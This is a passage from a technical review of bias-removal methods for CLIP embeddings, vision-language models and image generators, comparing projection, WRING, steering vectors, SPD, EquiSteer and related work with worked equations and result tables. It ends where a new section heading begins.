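$$\text{bias}(v)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)=\frac{v\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\|v\|}$$

To remove sex, projection replaces v with v − Pv, where Pv is the part of v in the subspace for sex. If the race directions are at right angles to that subspace, Pv contributes nothing to the numerator, which stays the same. The vector itself gets shorter, so

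$$\text{bias}(v-Pv)=\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-Pv\|}\,\text{bias}(v)$$

The factor is greater than 1 whenever v has any component in the removed subspace. If a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.6 in that subspace, the remainder has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The factor is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a racial bias of 0.10 becomes 0.125. A component of 0.3 would enlarge other biases by only 5%, and a component of 0.1 by 0.5%.

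If race and sex are not at right angles, some of the racial bias comes from the removed component. Call this amount g = Pv·(d₁ − d₂). For a vector of length 1,

$$\text{bias}(v-Pv)=\frac{\text{bias}(v)}{\|v-Pv\|}-\frac{g}{\|v-Pv\|}$$

The bias shrinks only if the subtraction outweighs the enlargement. In the example, that happens when g is between 0.02 and 0.18. At g = 0.05, the bias falls from 0.10 to about 0.06. Below 0.02 it grows, and above 0.18 it ends up larger than it was, with the opposite sign. So the removal can reduce the racial bias even if only slightly more than a fifth of that bias comes from the removed component.

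### Replacing the removed part

The alternative that Gerych and colleagues propose, WRING (weighted rotational debiasing), fills the gap with a neutral vector of the same length:

$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-Pv+\|Pv\|\,w$$

Here w has length 1, lies in the removed subspace and is equally similar to every group. If the columns of A are the group directions, scaled to length 1, then w points along A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying that vector by Aᵀ gives **1**, so it is equally similar to each group.

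Suppose the directions for women and men are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query's component in that plane is (0.6, 0). WRING changes this component to about (0.42, 0.42), which still has length 0.6, so the whole vector keeps its length of 1. An unrelated bias of 0.10 stays at 0.10. A racial bias that isn't at right angles to sex can still change, but without the enlargement factor.

With two groups, WRING comes close to deleting only the difference between the group directions. It keeps what the two directions have in common and stretches that part to make up for the lost length. Plain projection also deletes the common part.

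### Tests on faces, dogs and clothes

Gerych and colleagues tested three CLIP models on two sets of faces (FairFace and CelebA), a set of dogs with labels for breed and background, and a set of clothing pictures. For faces, they used query words such as "attractive", "bossy" and "exotic", which Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled for the audit *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They measured bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset.

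They removed one attribute at a time and measured the bias for it and for another attribute. The group directions came either from texts, with a neutral text subtracted, or from the average embedding of each group's pictures. The table gives the remaining bias for the removed attribute, followed by the average change in the other bias:

| Edit | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
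| None | 0.167 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| Projection, text directions | 0.150, −0.6% | 0.161, −0.3% | 0.162, +0.6% |
| Projection, picture directions | 0.048, +26.7% | 0.047, +20.8% | 0.040, +5.3% |
| SFID | 0.146, +4.8% | 0.152, +1.4% | 0.131, −0.4% |
| WRING, text directions | 0.152, −0.8% | 0.158, +1.0% | 0.153, +0.3% |
| WRING, picture directions | 0.048, +0.4% | 0.045, −1.5% | 0.044, +1.6% |

With picture directions, projection and WRING reduced the targeted bias about equally, but only projection noticeably increased the other bias. Projection's effect on the other bias had a reported spread of 16 to 21 percentage points around each average, so it probably lowered that bias in some cases. In the paper's main charts, increases and decreases both count as harmful, so these signed averages are better evidence of amplification.

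The largest effects came from removing race on CelebA, where CLIP had predicted the race labels. With ViT-L/14 and words about behavior, projection changed sex bias by an average of 20.5 percentage points. The original bias was 17.7 points, so it must have increased for at least some words. WRING changed sex bias by 0.5 points.

For the clothing pictures, Gerych and colleagues mainly report search accuracy, which WRING usually changed little. One exception was removing color from the LAION-trained model, where accuracy at finding tops fell from 81.3% to 63.2% with WRING and to 77.1% with projection.

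They also removed sex from CLIP and tested it on CelebA's hair-color task, this time including FairerCLIP, a 2024 method that uses attribute labels and training to make embeddings less statistically dependent on the attribute. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the groups differ by sex or by an attribute that the edit did not target, with the reported accuracy gap in parentheses:

| Edit | Sex | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
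|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% (17.0) | 87.4% (1.6) | 86.4% (5.3) | 85.9% (5.0) |
| Projection | 78.9% (11.9) | 85.1% (5.1) | 85.3% (6.4) | 84.6% (7.3) |
| WRING | 80.6% (9.2) | 85.6% (4.1) | 85.0% (8.9) | 85.2% (5.2) |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8% (11.7) | 82.7% (13.5) | 83.3% (12.8) | 84.2% (13.5) |

FairerCLIP helped the worst group by sex the most but did worst on the other three attributes. Less than half of the growth in its gaps came from lower accuracy in the worst group, and the rest came from higher accuracy in other groups, so the gaps are less alarming than they look. On the untargeted attributes, WRING's worst-group accuracy was within 0.7 points of projection's, and for skin tone it was slightly lower. This test therefore gives little support to the claim that WRING protects other attributes better than projection does.

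### When the enlargement matters

Gerych and colleagues set out the problem with only the query edited. In that case, the enlargement factor can't explain the search results, because every picture's score for a given query is divided by the same length ‖v − Pv‖. Dividing all the scores by 0.8 widens the differences between them but leaves the pictures in the same order, so the same people appear in the top results.

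A more likely cause is that projection deletes too much. The average picture of a woman and the average picture of a man are both face photographs, so their embeddings probably share most of their content. Projecting out both averages removes this shared content from the query, a weakness that Chuang and colleagues' plain projection also has with captions. WRING keeps the shared content. The results with text directions fit this explanation. Subtracting the neutral text had already removed most of the shared content, and projection then left the other bias almost unchanged. But projection also did little to the targeted bias in that case, so this evidence is weak. A better test would compare WRING with a projection that deletes only the difference between the average pictures.

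It's also doubtful that the race and sex directions taken from pictures are at right angles. Gerych and colleagues report a maximum average similarity of 0.0256 between directions for different attributes. This figure and its standard deviation are the same for FairFace and CelebA. Two different sets of photographs would be very unlikely to give identical values, so the figure presumably comes from the texts, which were the same for both.

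The lengths left after removal matter when CLIP compares scores from different edited texts, as it does in labelling. Suppose the texts for "nurse" and "doctor" have components of 0.6 and 0.2 in the removed subspace, and a picture scores 0.20 and 0.22 against what remains of them. Dividing by the remaining lengths, 0.8 and 0.98, gives 0.250 and 0.225, so the label changes from "doctor" to "nurse". The lengths can also change search results if the pictures are edited, because each picture's score is then divided by its own remaining length, or if the search returns everything above a fixed score.

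If an edit lengthens all the embeddings by the same factor, a classifier trained on them can compensate by learning smaller weights. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove the stronger result that two linear projections that remove the same subspace lead to exactly the same predictions after retraining, provided that the training has a unique best solution and no penalty on large weights. With such a penalty, the predictions usually differ. The theorem doesn't cover WRING, which isn't a linear projection. A retrained classifier may still rely more on race once it can't use sex, but that would be because of what it learned, not the length of the vectors.

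Holstege and colleagues' eraser removes one attribute while protecting another chosen attribute. They demonstrated it on the pixels of 10,000 CelebA photographs, selected so that 90% of the smiling people wore glasses and 90% of the others did not. Erasing the smile from such pictures also tends to erase evidence of glasses. Their eraser prevented this by darkening the area around the eyes in people with glasses and lightening it in people without, which exaggerated the difference. This works only for attributes that someone has chosen to protect and has labels for, whereas WRING is meant to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

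Projection doesn't always remove the targeted bias either. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore edits each query in two steps. It first projects out directions taken from texts written for that query, such as "a photo of a male nurse", and then adjusts the result until it is equally similar to relevant pictures of women and men. In the paper's illustration, the query for a doctor starts 0.10 closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women. Projection only halves this difference, and the second step removes the rest. When Gerych and colleagues later replaced the projection step with WRING, the bias for the other attribute changed considerably less on FairFace.

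Removing sex bias can increase racial bias even without projection. Hamidieh and colleagues found this in DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained to weaken associations with sex.

### People in two groups at once

Search results can be balanced by sex and by race and still be skewed against Black women. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and the top 100 results contain 10, 40, 40 and 10 respectively. Half of the results are women and half are Black, so the skews for sex and race are both zero. But Black women make up 25% of the pool and only 10% of the results, a skew of ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.92.

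*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) distinguishes three ways of forming groups. Independent groups use one attribute at a time (women, men, Black people, white people), while intersectional groups use every combination of the attributes' values. Gerrymandering groups include both kinds plus the group of everyone, so two attributes with two values each give nine groups.

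The same problem affects linear erasure. Suppose the four groups are equally large and, after erasure, women and men have the same average embedding, as do Black and white people. The average for Black women and for white men can still be a nonzero vector e, while the average for Black men and for white women is −e. Sex and race then each satisfy linear guardedness, but a linear probe can tell Black women from everyone else better than a constant guess. Removing the differences among all four groups can require removing three directions, rather than the two needed to remove sex and race separately.

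CLIP seems to score images of Black women differently in ways that race and sex alone don't predict. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used 18,000 artificial faces that varied independently in race, sex, age, smile, lighting and pose. They scored each face by its similarity to texts about traits such as warmth and competence, minus its similarity to a neutral text. In seven of eight trait categories, some of them negative, frowning Black women had the lowest scores of any group. Their competence score rose more steeply with smiling than any other group's, and was mostly the highest at the widest smiles. With age, Black women's warmth scores fell and then rose, while white women's rose and then fell.

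These age patterns did not appear in FairFace or UTKFace, which both contain real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences in expression and lighting hid them, since smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. If so, a test on FairFace could miss a side effect on Black women. The artificial faces were not perfectly matched either, since brightness differed slightly between the groups. The study also covers only one version of CLIP.

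Hamidieh and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an openly trained version of CLIP, linked "homemaker" to Indian women much more than to other women, which is another combined effect of race and sex. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) measured far more skew on generated pictures that vary race and sex together than on existing datasets that label single attributes.

Tests of debiasing methods mostly look at one attribute at a time. *SANER* (2024) acknowledges this about its own experiments and the earlier ones that it followed, and so do the race and sex results for WRING. Lian and colleagues did test combinations. On CelebA they compared four groups by sex and age, averaging over the hair-color labels the largest difference between groups in how often CLIP recognized the label. On COCO they measured the MaxSkew of search results for four groups by sex and skin tone:

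| Edit | Hair-color gap | Search skew | Right picture in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Plain projection | 26.0 | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Calibrated projection | 26.1 | 0.138 | 75.2% |
| SFID | 23.9 | 0.132 | 77.4% |
| FairerCLIP | 24.0 | 0.102 | 76.8% |
| Closed-form edit | 23.6 | 0.101 | 81.1% |

Both projections made the hair-color gap slightly worse and left the search skew about the same, while making searches much less accurate. The closed-form edit did better on all three measures. It keeps every vector at length 1, deletes only differences between groups, and can use the four combinations as its groups, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. Even the best result left most of the original gap and about three quarters of the skew. FairerCLIP reduced the skew almost as much, but on FACET's occupations its average gap between women and men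 was 9.2 points, compared with 8.9 for unedited CLIP, perhaps because it was trained on close-up faces, as SFID was.

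## Models that describe images and models that draw them

CLIP only compares pictures with texts. Other vision-language models write about pictures, and image generators make pictures from text. Edits to CLIP's embeddings may have little effect on systems built on top of it, so researchers also edit the vectors inside the models that write or draw.

### Steering a model while it writes

A model such as LLaVA divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each, called a visual token. A projection layer converts these tokens into a form that a language model can process together with the prompt. The language model then writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. Each of its layers adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Steering means editing that vector while the model writes.

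Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, wanted to stop LLaVA 1.5 from commenting on people's apparent race or body type when this is inappropriate. For race, their method works like this:

1. Run the model on examples that lead it to mention race and on ordinary examples that don't, and record its internal vectors at one layer.
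2. Subtract the average vector for the ordinary examples from the average for the others, and scale the difference to length 1. This is the steering vector u.
3. While the model writes, replace every residual vector r with r − u(u·r), which removes the part along u.

The last step is an orthogonal projection, as in many erasers for language models. But u separates responses that mention race from responses that don't, while an eraser fitted to race labels removes directions that separate people of different races. The edit should make the model less likely to mention race, but the model may still recognise it.

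The researchers computed u from 1,000 generated pictures of people and from LLaVA training examples that mention no such attributes. They tried 32 candidate vectors on five examples and kept the best. On real photographs from COCO, mentions of race fell by 65% when measured by counting word pairs and by 57% when measured with GPT-4o. A third estimate, which used human labels to correct the automatic counts, was 62%, with a margin of error of 29 points. GPT-4o rated 64.5% of the original descriptions and 64.3% of the steered ones as matching their pictures. This check mainly catches invented details, so leaving something out would not lower a steered description's rating.

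Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 1.8 million responses from LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2, in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*. They compared the vector described above, which they call dataset-based, with one that requires only a single picture and a list of words. To compute this "gradient vector", they ask the model directly about the attribute and change the visual tokens by one small step meant to make the listed words more likely. The resulting change in the model's internal vectors becomes the steering vector. The table shows how many mentions GPT-4o counted per 1,000 responses:

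| Model and pictures | Mentions of | No steering | Dataset vector | Gradient vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, generated pictures | Race | 235 | 46 | 257 |
| LLaVA, generated pictures | Sex | 1,103 | 842 | 945 |
| LLaVA, FACET | Race | 21 | 1 | 23 |
| LLaVA, FACET | Sex | 1,095 | 949 | 1,117 |
| Llama, generated pictures | Race | 437 | 194 | 329 |
| Llama, generated pictures | Sex | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 |
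| Llama, FACET | Race | 136 | 24 | 77 |
| Llama, FACET | Sex | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 |

The dataset vector removed more than half of the mentions of race in every row, but it worked less well for sex and increased Llama's mentions of sex on FACET. This may be partly due to English grammar, since it is hard to describe someone at any length without writing "he", "she", "man" or "woman".

Steering also changed other parts of the models' descriptions. With the dataset vector for race, LLaVA named the person's occupation correctly 30% less often on the generated pictures. With the dataset vector for age, Llama named it 42% more often on FACET. GPT-4o, which checked whether descriptions matched their pictures, again found no significant difference for LLaVA, so it missed a substantial change in content.

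How often a model mentions race is also a poor measure of how evenly it treats people, because a model can avoid mentioning race and still write more negatively about some groups. In LLaVA's unsteered responses, the racial groups with the most and the fewest negative descriptions differed by 20 per 1,000 responses. The dataset vector reduced this gap to 14 and the gradient vector to 11, although the gradient vector had slightly increased mentions of race. For Llama, the gap fell from 41 to 29 with the dataset vector but rose to 49 with the gradient vector.

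### Whether the bias comes from the picture or the language model

A model that describes images might write "he" for a woman in a guard's uniform because it associates guards with men. It might also call a doctor a nurse because she is a woman. The model has to rely more on the sex visible in the picture to correct the first mistake, and less to correct the second.

In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to stop models from describing people with the wrong pronoun. They restrict how visual tokens and text tokens exchange information inside the model, without erasing anything. They tried five patterns of exchange with LLaVA on 5,000 FACET pictures balanced by sex. Letting the text draw on the picture, but not the reverse, worked best, raising the score from 0.927 to 0.991, where 1 means that the model never named the wrong sex. In the main tests, LLaVA's score on COCO rose from 0.671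 to 0.998, but the score of another model, Shikra, fell from 0.918 to 0.890 on FACET.

The score is supposed to leave out responses that name no sex, but the published numbers don't fit that description. When information could flow only from the text to the picture, nine responses named a sex, and the score was 0.9994. One mistake in nine would have given 0.89, so the calculation apparently counts responses that name no sex as correct. DeAR, which Zhao, Wei and colleagues tested for comparison, got a perfect score on FACET, although LLaVA named a sex in fewer than 1% of its responses when DeAR was applied.

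Responses that name no sex can explain only part of ViD's improvement, however. LLaVA named the wrong sex in about 363 of the 5,000 responses before the change and in about 46 afterwards. Only 209 of the later responses named no sex. Even if all of those would otherwise have named the wrong sex, more than 100 other mistakes disappeared.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from associations in the language model. Their results are consistent with this, but relying more on the picture would also correct misreadings unrelated to stereotypes. They acknowledge that they assumed the causal diagram behind their method rather than inferring it from data.

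Tests of occupation bias often use pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's sex. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test which of two jobs a model chooses, such as "lawyer" or "legal secretary". The question is the same for both pictures, so any difference in the answers must come from the picture. The association between women and secretaries may still be in the language model. If so, removing either sex from the image representation or the association from the language model would be enough to remove the difference.

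Projecting sex out of the visual representations hardly helped in this test. The average difference in LLaVA's choices fell only from 23.2 to 22.4 percentage points, while the researchers' own method, CED, reduced it to 7.9. CED uses the direction for sex without deleting it:

1. Shift the picture's representation toward the other sex.
2. Run the language model on both the original and the shifted version.
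3. Find the layer at which the two sets of predictions differ most, and combine them there, with more weight on the confident ones.

If the shift worked perfectly, the man's picture and the woman's picture would produce the same two sets of predictions, and the combined answers would be identical whatever the language model had learned. CED's success therefore suggests that the visual representations contain a direction for sex that affects the answers. The projection probably failed because the language model could still infer the person's sex from the remaining representation, which is common after removing only a few directions.

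Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GGSS*, had more success with edits to the visual tokens. They adapted INLP, LEACE and other methods to four text-writing models and compared them with their own. GGSS finds the directions in which pictures of the same person differ when only race or sex changes. It then rotates each visual token away from those directions without changing its length, and a "gate" makes the rotation larger for tokens that contain more of the attribute. The tests asked about a person's salary or education, which of two versions of a person earns more, and whether someone is a nurse or a doctor. The table shows the average change in bias for versions of each method that preserve length:

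| Method | Pixtral 12B | Qwen3-VL 4B | LLaVA-Mistral 7B | LLaVA-Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | −71% | −26% | −52% | −45% |
| LEACE with the gate | −72% | −31% | −67% | −84% |
| INLP | −31% | −49% | −78% | −86% |
| GGSS | −55% | −60% | −80% | −90% |

Editing what the language model receives from the picture can therefore reduce bias a lot, even if the stereotype remains in the language model. Instructing the model to be fair was unreliable, and on one test it increased LLaVA-Vicuna's bias by 85%.

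Some of these numbers are based on few pictures. For LLaVA-Vicuna, GGSS reduced the gap between men and women in the nurse-or-doctor test from 60 to 2.5 points. All the reported gaps are multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a test with 40 pictures of each sex, so the remaining gap probably comes from a single picture. Sun and colleagues also chose each method's strength using the same tests they report, but GGSS still reduced bias when they chose the strength using separate people.

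GGSS preserved general ability, keeping scores on a broad set of questions within 0.6 points of the original, while INLP lowered Pixtral's score by 6.1 points. But at the strength that minimised bias, models became much worse at identifying the apparent race or sex of a face, which is a problem when a user legitimately asks for a description. Half strength was a reasonable compromise for Qwen3-VL. It achieved 55% of the reduction in bias on the multiple-choice questions, and the model's recognition of race stayed within four points of the original.

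### Balance instead of absence

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. A text encoder, often CLIP's, converts the prompt into embeddings, and cross-attention layers use these embeddings at every step to steer the picture toward the prompt.

A written description can leave out a person's sex, but a picture of a person usually has to show it. If 95% of the nurses in a generator's training pictures were women, it would probably still draw women about 95% of the time after an eraser removed all information about sex from the embedding of "a photo of a nurse". The usual aim is therefore to balance the sexes across many pictures, such as half women and half men, rather than to remove sex from each picture.

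The absence of information about sex can conflict with balance between the sexes. If a generator drew a woman for every prompt, including "a male nurse", a probe could not recover the requested sex from the pictures, but the pictures would be as unbalanced as possible.

Researchers disagree about where in the generator the skew arises. *FAIRT2V* (2026) found that the sex CLIP's text embeddings associate with an occupation closely matches the sex that dominates in generated videos of it, and concluded that the embeddings are the main source of the bias. But the embeddings and videos could also match because both reflect the same statistics in the training data. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) trained probes on different parts of image generators and concluded that self-attention layers, which relate different parts of the picture to each other, mostly determine the details that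 the prompt doesn't specify.

Edits to the text embeddings are simple and require no retraining. *DebFilter* (2026) filters sex or age out of the embeddings, on the grounds that the generator amplifies any bias in them when it steers toward the prompt. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tested another embedding edit on the generator FLUX, with 100 pictures per profession. The unedited model's pictures of carpenters and judges were severely skewed by sex, and both the new edit and earlier methods made the results more diverse.

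### SPD and DeAR on Stable Diffusion XL

Zhao and colleagues, who developed SPD, put edited encoders into Stable Diffusion XL and generated ten pictures per prompt for 83 occupations. For neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person who works as a nurse", they report the share of pictures that show whichever sex is more common for that occupation, averaged over all occupations. They also counted how often the generator drew the wrong sex when the prompt named one:

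| Edit | Share of the dominant sex, neutral prompts | Wrong sex when the prompt names one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 2.4% |
| CLIP-clip | 82.0% | 2.1% |
| SFID | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| SPD | 78.7% | 0.8% |
| DeAR | 99.9% | 44.6% |

It would be natural to compare these shares with 50%, but a perfectly balanced generator would score higher than that. If each picture is equally likely to show a woman or a man, ten pictures split exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time. In every other case, one sex dominates by chance. With K as the number of women among the ten, the expected share of the dominant sex is

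$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{E|K-5|}{10}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{5\times 252}{1024}\approx 0.623$$

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five pictures out of ten. The best score to hope for is thus about 62%. With 1,000 pictures per prompt it would be 51.3%.

SPD removed about 22% of the excess over 62.3%, or 14% of the excess over 50%. The reported shares correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 830, so they probably come from a single run. If so, SPD's improvement is 38 pictures, which is probably more than chance. The improvements from SFID and CLIP-clip are 14 and 10 pictures, which could easily be chance.

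With SPD, the generator drew the right sex more than 99% of the time when the prompt named one. This suggests that SPD left plenty of information about sex in what the generator receives, since the generator could not have matched the prompts so reliably without it.

DeAR's results are close to those of the generator that ignores the prompt. Its error rates for prompts naming a man and prompts naming a woman differed by 89.3 points and averaged 44.6%, so one rate must have been 89.3% and the other zero. With neutral prompts, all but one of the 830 pictures showed the dominant sex for their occupation. The generator apparently drew almost everyone as the same sex. This didn't happen when DeAR was applied to another generator, CoDi, which then drew the wrong sex 5.4% of the time, about as often as the unedited model.

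### Adding a randomly chosen sex

If the generator has to draw some sex, an edit can choose it at random. EquiSteer, the method of Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, does this in the outputs of the cross-attention layers. It first computes a vector for "male" and one for "female" from pairs of contrasting prompts. For each new picture it then takes four steps:

1. Check how strongly the outputs of one early layer point along these vectors. If they do so strongly, the prompt probably names a sex, and the method changes nothing.
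2. Otherwise, draw "male" or "female" at random with equal probability.
3. Project out both vectors, which erases any sex already present.
4. Add the vector for the chosen sex, about as strongly as it would appear if the prompt had named that sex.

The researchers tested these parts separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with eight occupations and 1,000 pictures per neutral prompt. They report average distances from an even split, which the table converts into shares. (The last two columns assume that the requested sex was the more common one for every occupation.)

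| Edit | Share of the dominant sex, neutral prompts | Right sex for "male" prompts | Right sex for "female" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | – | – |
| Add only | 66.5% | 87.9% | 98.1% |
| Erase, then add | 59.5% | 73.0% | 89.4% |
| Erase and add, unless the prompt names a sex | 55.1% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

Adding a sex produced most of the improvement, and erasing first brought the results closer to balance. The table has no row for erasing alone. The nearest equivalent, SPD, left most of the skew in place.

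On Stable Diffusion XL, EquiSteer reduced the dominant sex's share from 88.1% to 57.5%, a much larger change than SPD achieved. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Gaintseva and colleagues used only eight occupations, which they picked for their strong bias, and had CLIP judge the pictures instead of BLIP-2. EquiSteer also reduced the average distance from equal shares for five racial groups from 17.2 to 4.2 points. It works less well when a prompt describes several people, because it makes one decision for the whole picture.

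Edits made for other reasons can disturb the balance too. *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure (here meaning stopping a generator from drawing something), found that after "clock" or "cat" was erased, neutral prompts produced pictures more like those for men than those for women.

### Is unfairness in generators an evaluation problem?

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that generators remain unfair mainly because researchers evaluate them badly. Their argument goes roughly like this:

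1. How biased a generator seems depends on the wording of the prompts, the random seeds, the judge and the treatment of refusals.
2. Papers make these choices differently and often don't report them.
3. Readers therefore can't tell whether a new method reduced the bias, measured it differently or moved it elsewhere.
4. So evidence about what works doesn't accumulate, and this holds back progress more than a lack of remedies does.

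They propose that every claim about fairness should come with a "Fairness Card" that lists these choices. For example, readers can't interpret the share of 78.7% in the ten-picture test of SPD unless they know the number of pictures.

In their main experiment, the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women. In the worst-affected group, the share of texts with stereotyped words was 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, 23% for stories, 13% for reports of workplace incidents and 4% for personnel memos. An auditor with a limit of 5% would pass the model on the memos and fail it on everything else. For image generators, they cite earlier work in which changing "a person" to "one person" in the prompt altered the mix of people that two generators drew.

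These differences may well be real, because a model can use more stereotypes in stories than in memos. That is a reason to report the task, but it doesn't support the fourth step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in 0.7% of its pictures of nurses, and no reasonable choice of prompt or judge would make that result balanced.

Vladimirova and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that effort should go to the real causes, which are training data and commercial decisions. They reply that nobody can tell whether better data helped without a sound measurement. This is true, but it shows that progress requires evaluation, not that poor evaluation is the main cause of the failure. Another objection is that companies would fill in the cards as a formality and choose flattering prompts. The researchers reply that the cards standardise disclosure and not the definition of fairness, though they concede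 that companies could game them. A further objection is that unstable evaluation affects all generative models. They reply that it does more damage in fairness research, where a small change can reverse a verdict.

They also say their case would be weaker if large studies found that verdicts about fairness stay the same across prompts and judges. Gaintseva and colleagues provide a little evidence of this kind. They tested EquiSteer with 13 other prompt templates, including paraphrases, long descriptions and scenes with several people. The skew by sex fell by 48% to 89% for every type of prompt on both generators they tried. The reductions were as large or larger when GPT-4o judged the pictures instead of CLIP. The effect of a strong edit on a large skew can evidently persist when the prompt or judge changes, but a difference of three points between SPD and SFID might not.

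## Attributes that go together with the task

If women are nurses more often than men are, an embedding that helps a classifier find nurses also helps it find women, so erasing sex can make the classifier worse at finding nurses. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced INLP, reported that text classifiers treated the groups less equally when the attribute and the task label were more strongly correlated, and that erasure reduced accuracy more when the data were highly imbalanced. *MANCE* (2026) calls it "genuinely hard" to erase "male" while keeping the attributes most correlated with it, because each is a partial proxy for "male". In such cases it isn't obvious what would count as successful erasure.

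### What the task label reveals by itself

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men are nurses. Someone who knows only whether each person is a nurse can guess "woman" for the nurses and "man" for everyone else. This guess is right for 30 women and 90 men, or 60% of the time, and no edit to the embeddings can prevent it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call such guessing imputation. Conditional leakage is the additional information the embedding contains about the attribute among people with the same task label. For example, an embedding has conditional leakage if a probe can use it to tell female nurses from male nurses.

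Tests for an attribute can mislead if they don't separate it from the task. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that earlier attacks for extracting personal attributes from trained models did not seem to reveal more than imputation would have. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained text classifiers that did not use a concept, and then probed them for it. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept and the task label were uncorrelated, and it rose as the correlation grew, even though the representations contained only features for the task.

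Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that an embedding that is useful for a task always reveals something beyond what the task label reveals, provided that every picture leaves some doubt about its true label. There is always some attribute that the embedding helps to predict at least as much as it helps with the task. In their tests on face photographs, the features of a network trained to recognise smiles made it easier to predict the label "white". When they trained networks to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead. However, the theorem doesn't identify the attribute that leaks, and it may not be a sensitive one, so the theorem leaves open whether an eraser can hide one chosen attribute, such as race.

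For a single attribute, the strength of the association is easy to express. Write y for the task label and z for the attribute, both 0 or 1, and let

$$\beta=P(y=1\mid z=1)-P(y=1\mid z=0)$$

In the nurse example, β is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so imputation achieves an AUC of 1/2 + |β|/2, or 0.6, if ties count half. He and colleagues prove that no attacker can exceed this AUC without conditional leakage. A higher AUC therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one is inconclusive. A direct test computes the AUC separately among nurses and non-nurses and takes a weighted average. This conditional AUC is 0.5 when the attacker learns nothing about the attribute beyond what the label reveals.

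### Why overall and conditional guardedness conflict

Linear guardedness requires women and men to have the same average embedding. Its conditional version requires female and male nurses to have the same average, and likewise female and male non-nurses. He et al. prove that when β isn't zero, no embedding can satisfy both requirements and still be useful to a linear classifier for the task. For the proof, let s be any linear score computed from the edited embedding.

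1. Suppose that conditional guardedness holds. The average of s then depends only on the task label. Call it g₁ for nurses and g₀ for everyone else.
2. A group in which a share π are nurses has an average score of g₀ + π(g₁ − g₀).
3. The averages for women and men therefore differ by β(g₁ − g₀).
4. Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero.
5. Since β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so nurses and non-nurses have the same average score.

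This applies to every linear score, so nurses and non-nurses end up with the same average embedding, and no linear classifier can use the embedding to predict the task label better than a constant guess. The proof makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, but the result is exact only on data where the averages are equal, usually the data used to fit the eraser.

Nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict. If the embedding is fully independent of the attribute, any score computed from it that is also independent of the attribute within each task label must be independent of the task label. In fair classification, this is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. A method like Obliviator, which aims for full independence, can therefore keep the embedding useful for the task only by leaving some information about the attribute among examples with the same task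 label (conditional leakage).

A small example shows what an ordinary eraser does instead. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by draining the air through a chest tube. In the X-rays that He and colleagues studied, 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so β is 0.77. Suppose that the embedding has just two coordinates, x₁ = 1 for a pneumothorax and x₂ = 1 for a tube. The average difference between images with and without a tube is then (0.77, 1). An eraser has to delete this direction, and the only linear information left is the number x₁ − 0.77x₂:

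| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

Images with and without a tube now have the same average score, 0.11, as the eraser intends. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube still changes the score by 0.77. The score is also worse at detecting pneumothorax, because a pneumothorax with a tube scores only slightly higher than a healthy lung without a tube.

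He and colleagues turn this shift into a forecast of the damage. Suppose that the task score follows a bell curve in each of the four groups and that a pneumothorax raises it by Δ standard deviations. When a linear classifier compares a pneumothorax with a tube to a healthy lung without one, its AUC after erasure should be

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,\Delta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 1.5 and β = 0.77, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.60. For the opposite comparison, an untreated pneumothorax against a healthy lung with a tube, it rises to 0.97, but there are far fewer such pairs.

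### An attribute hidden until the label is known

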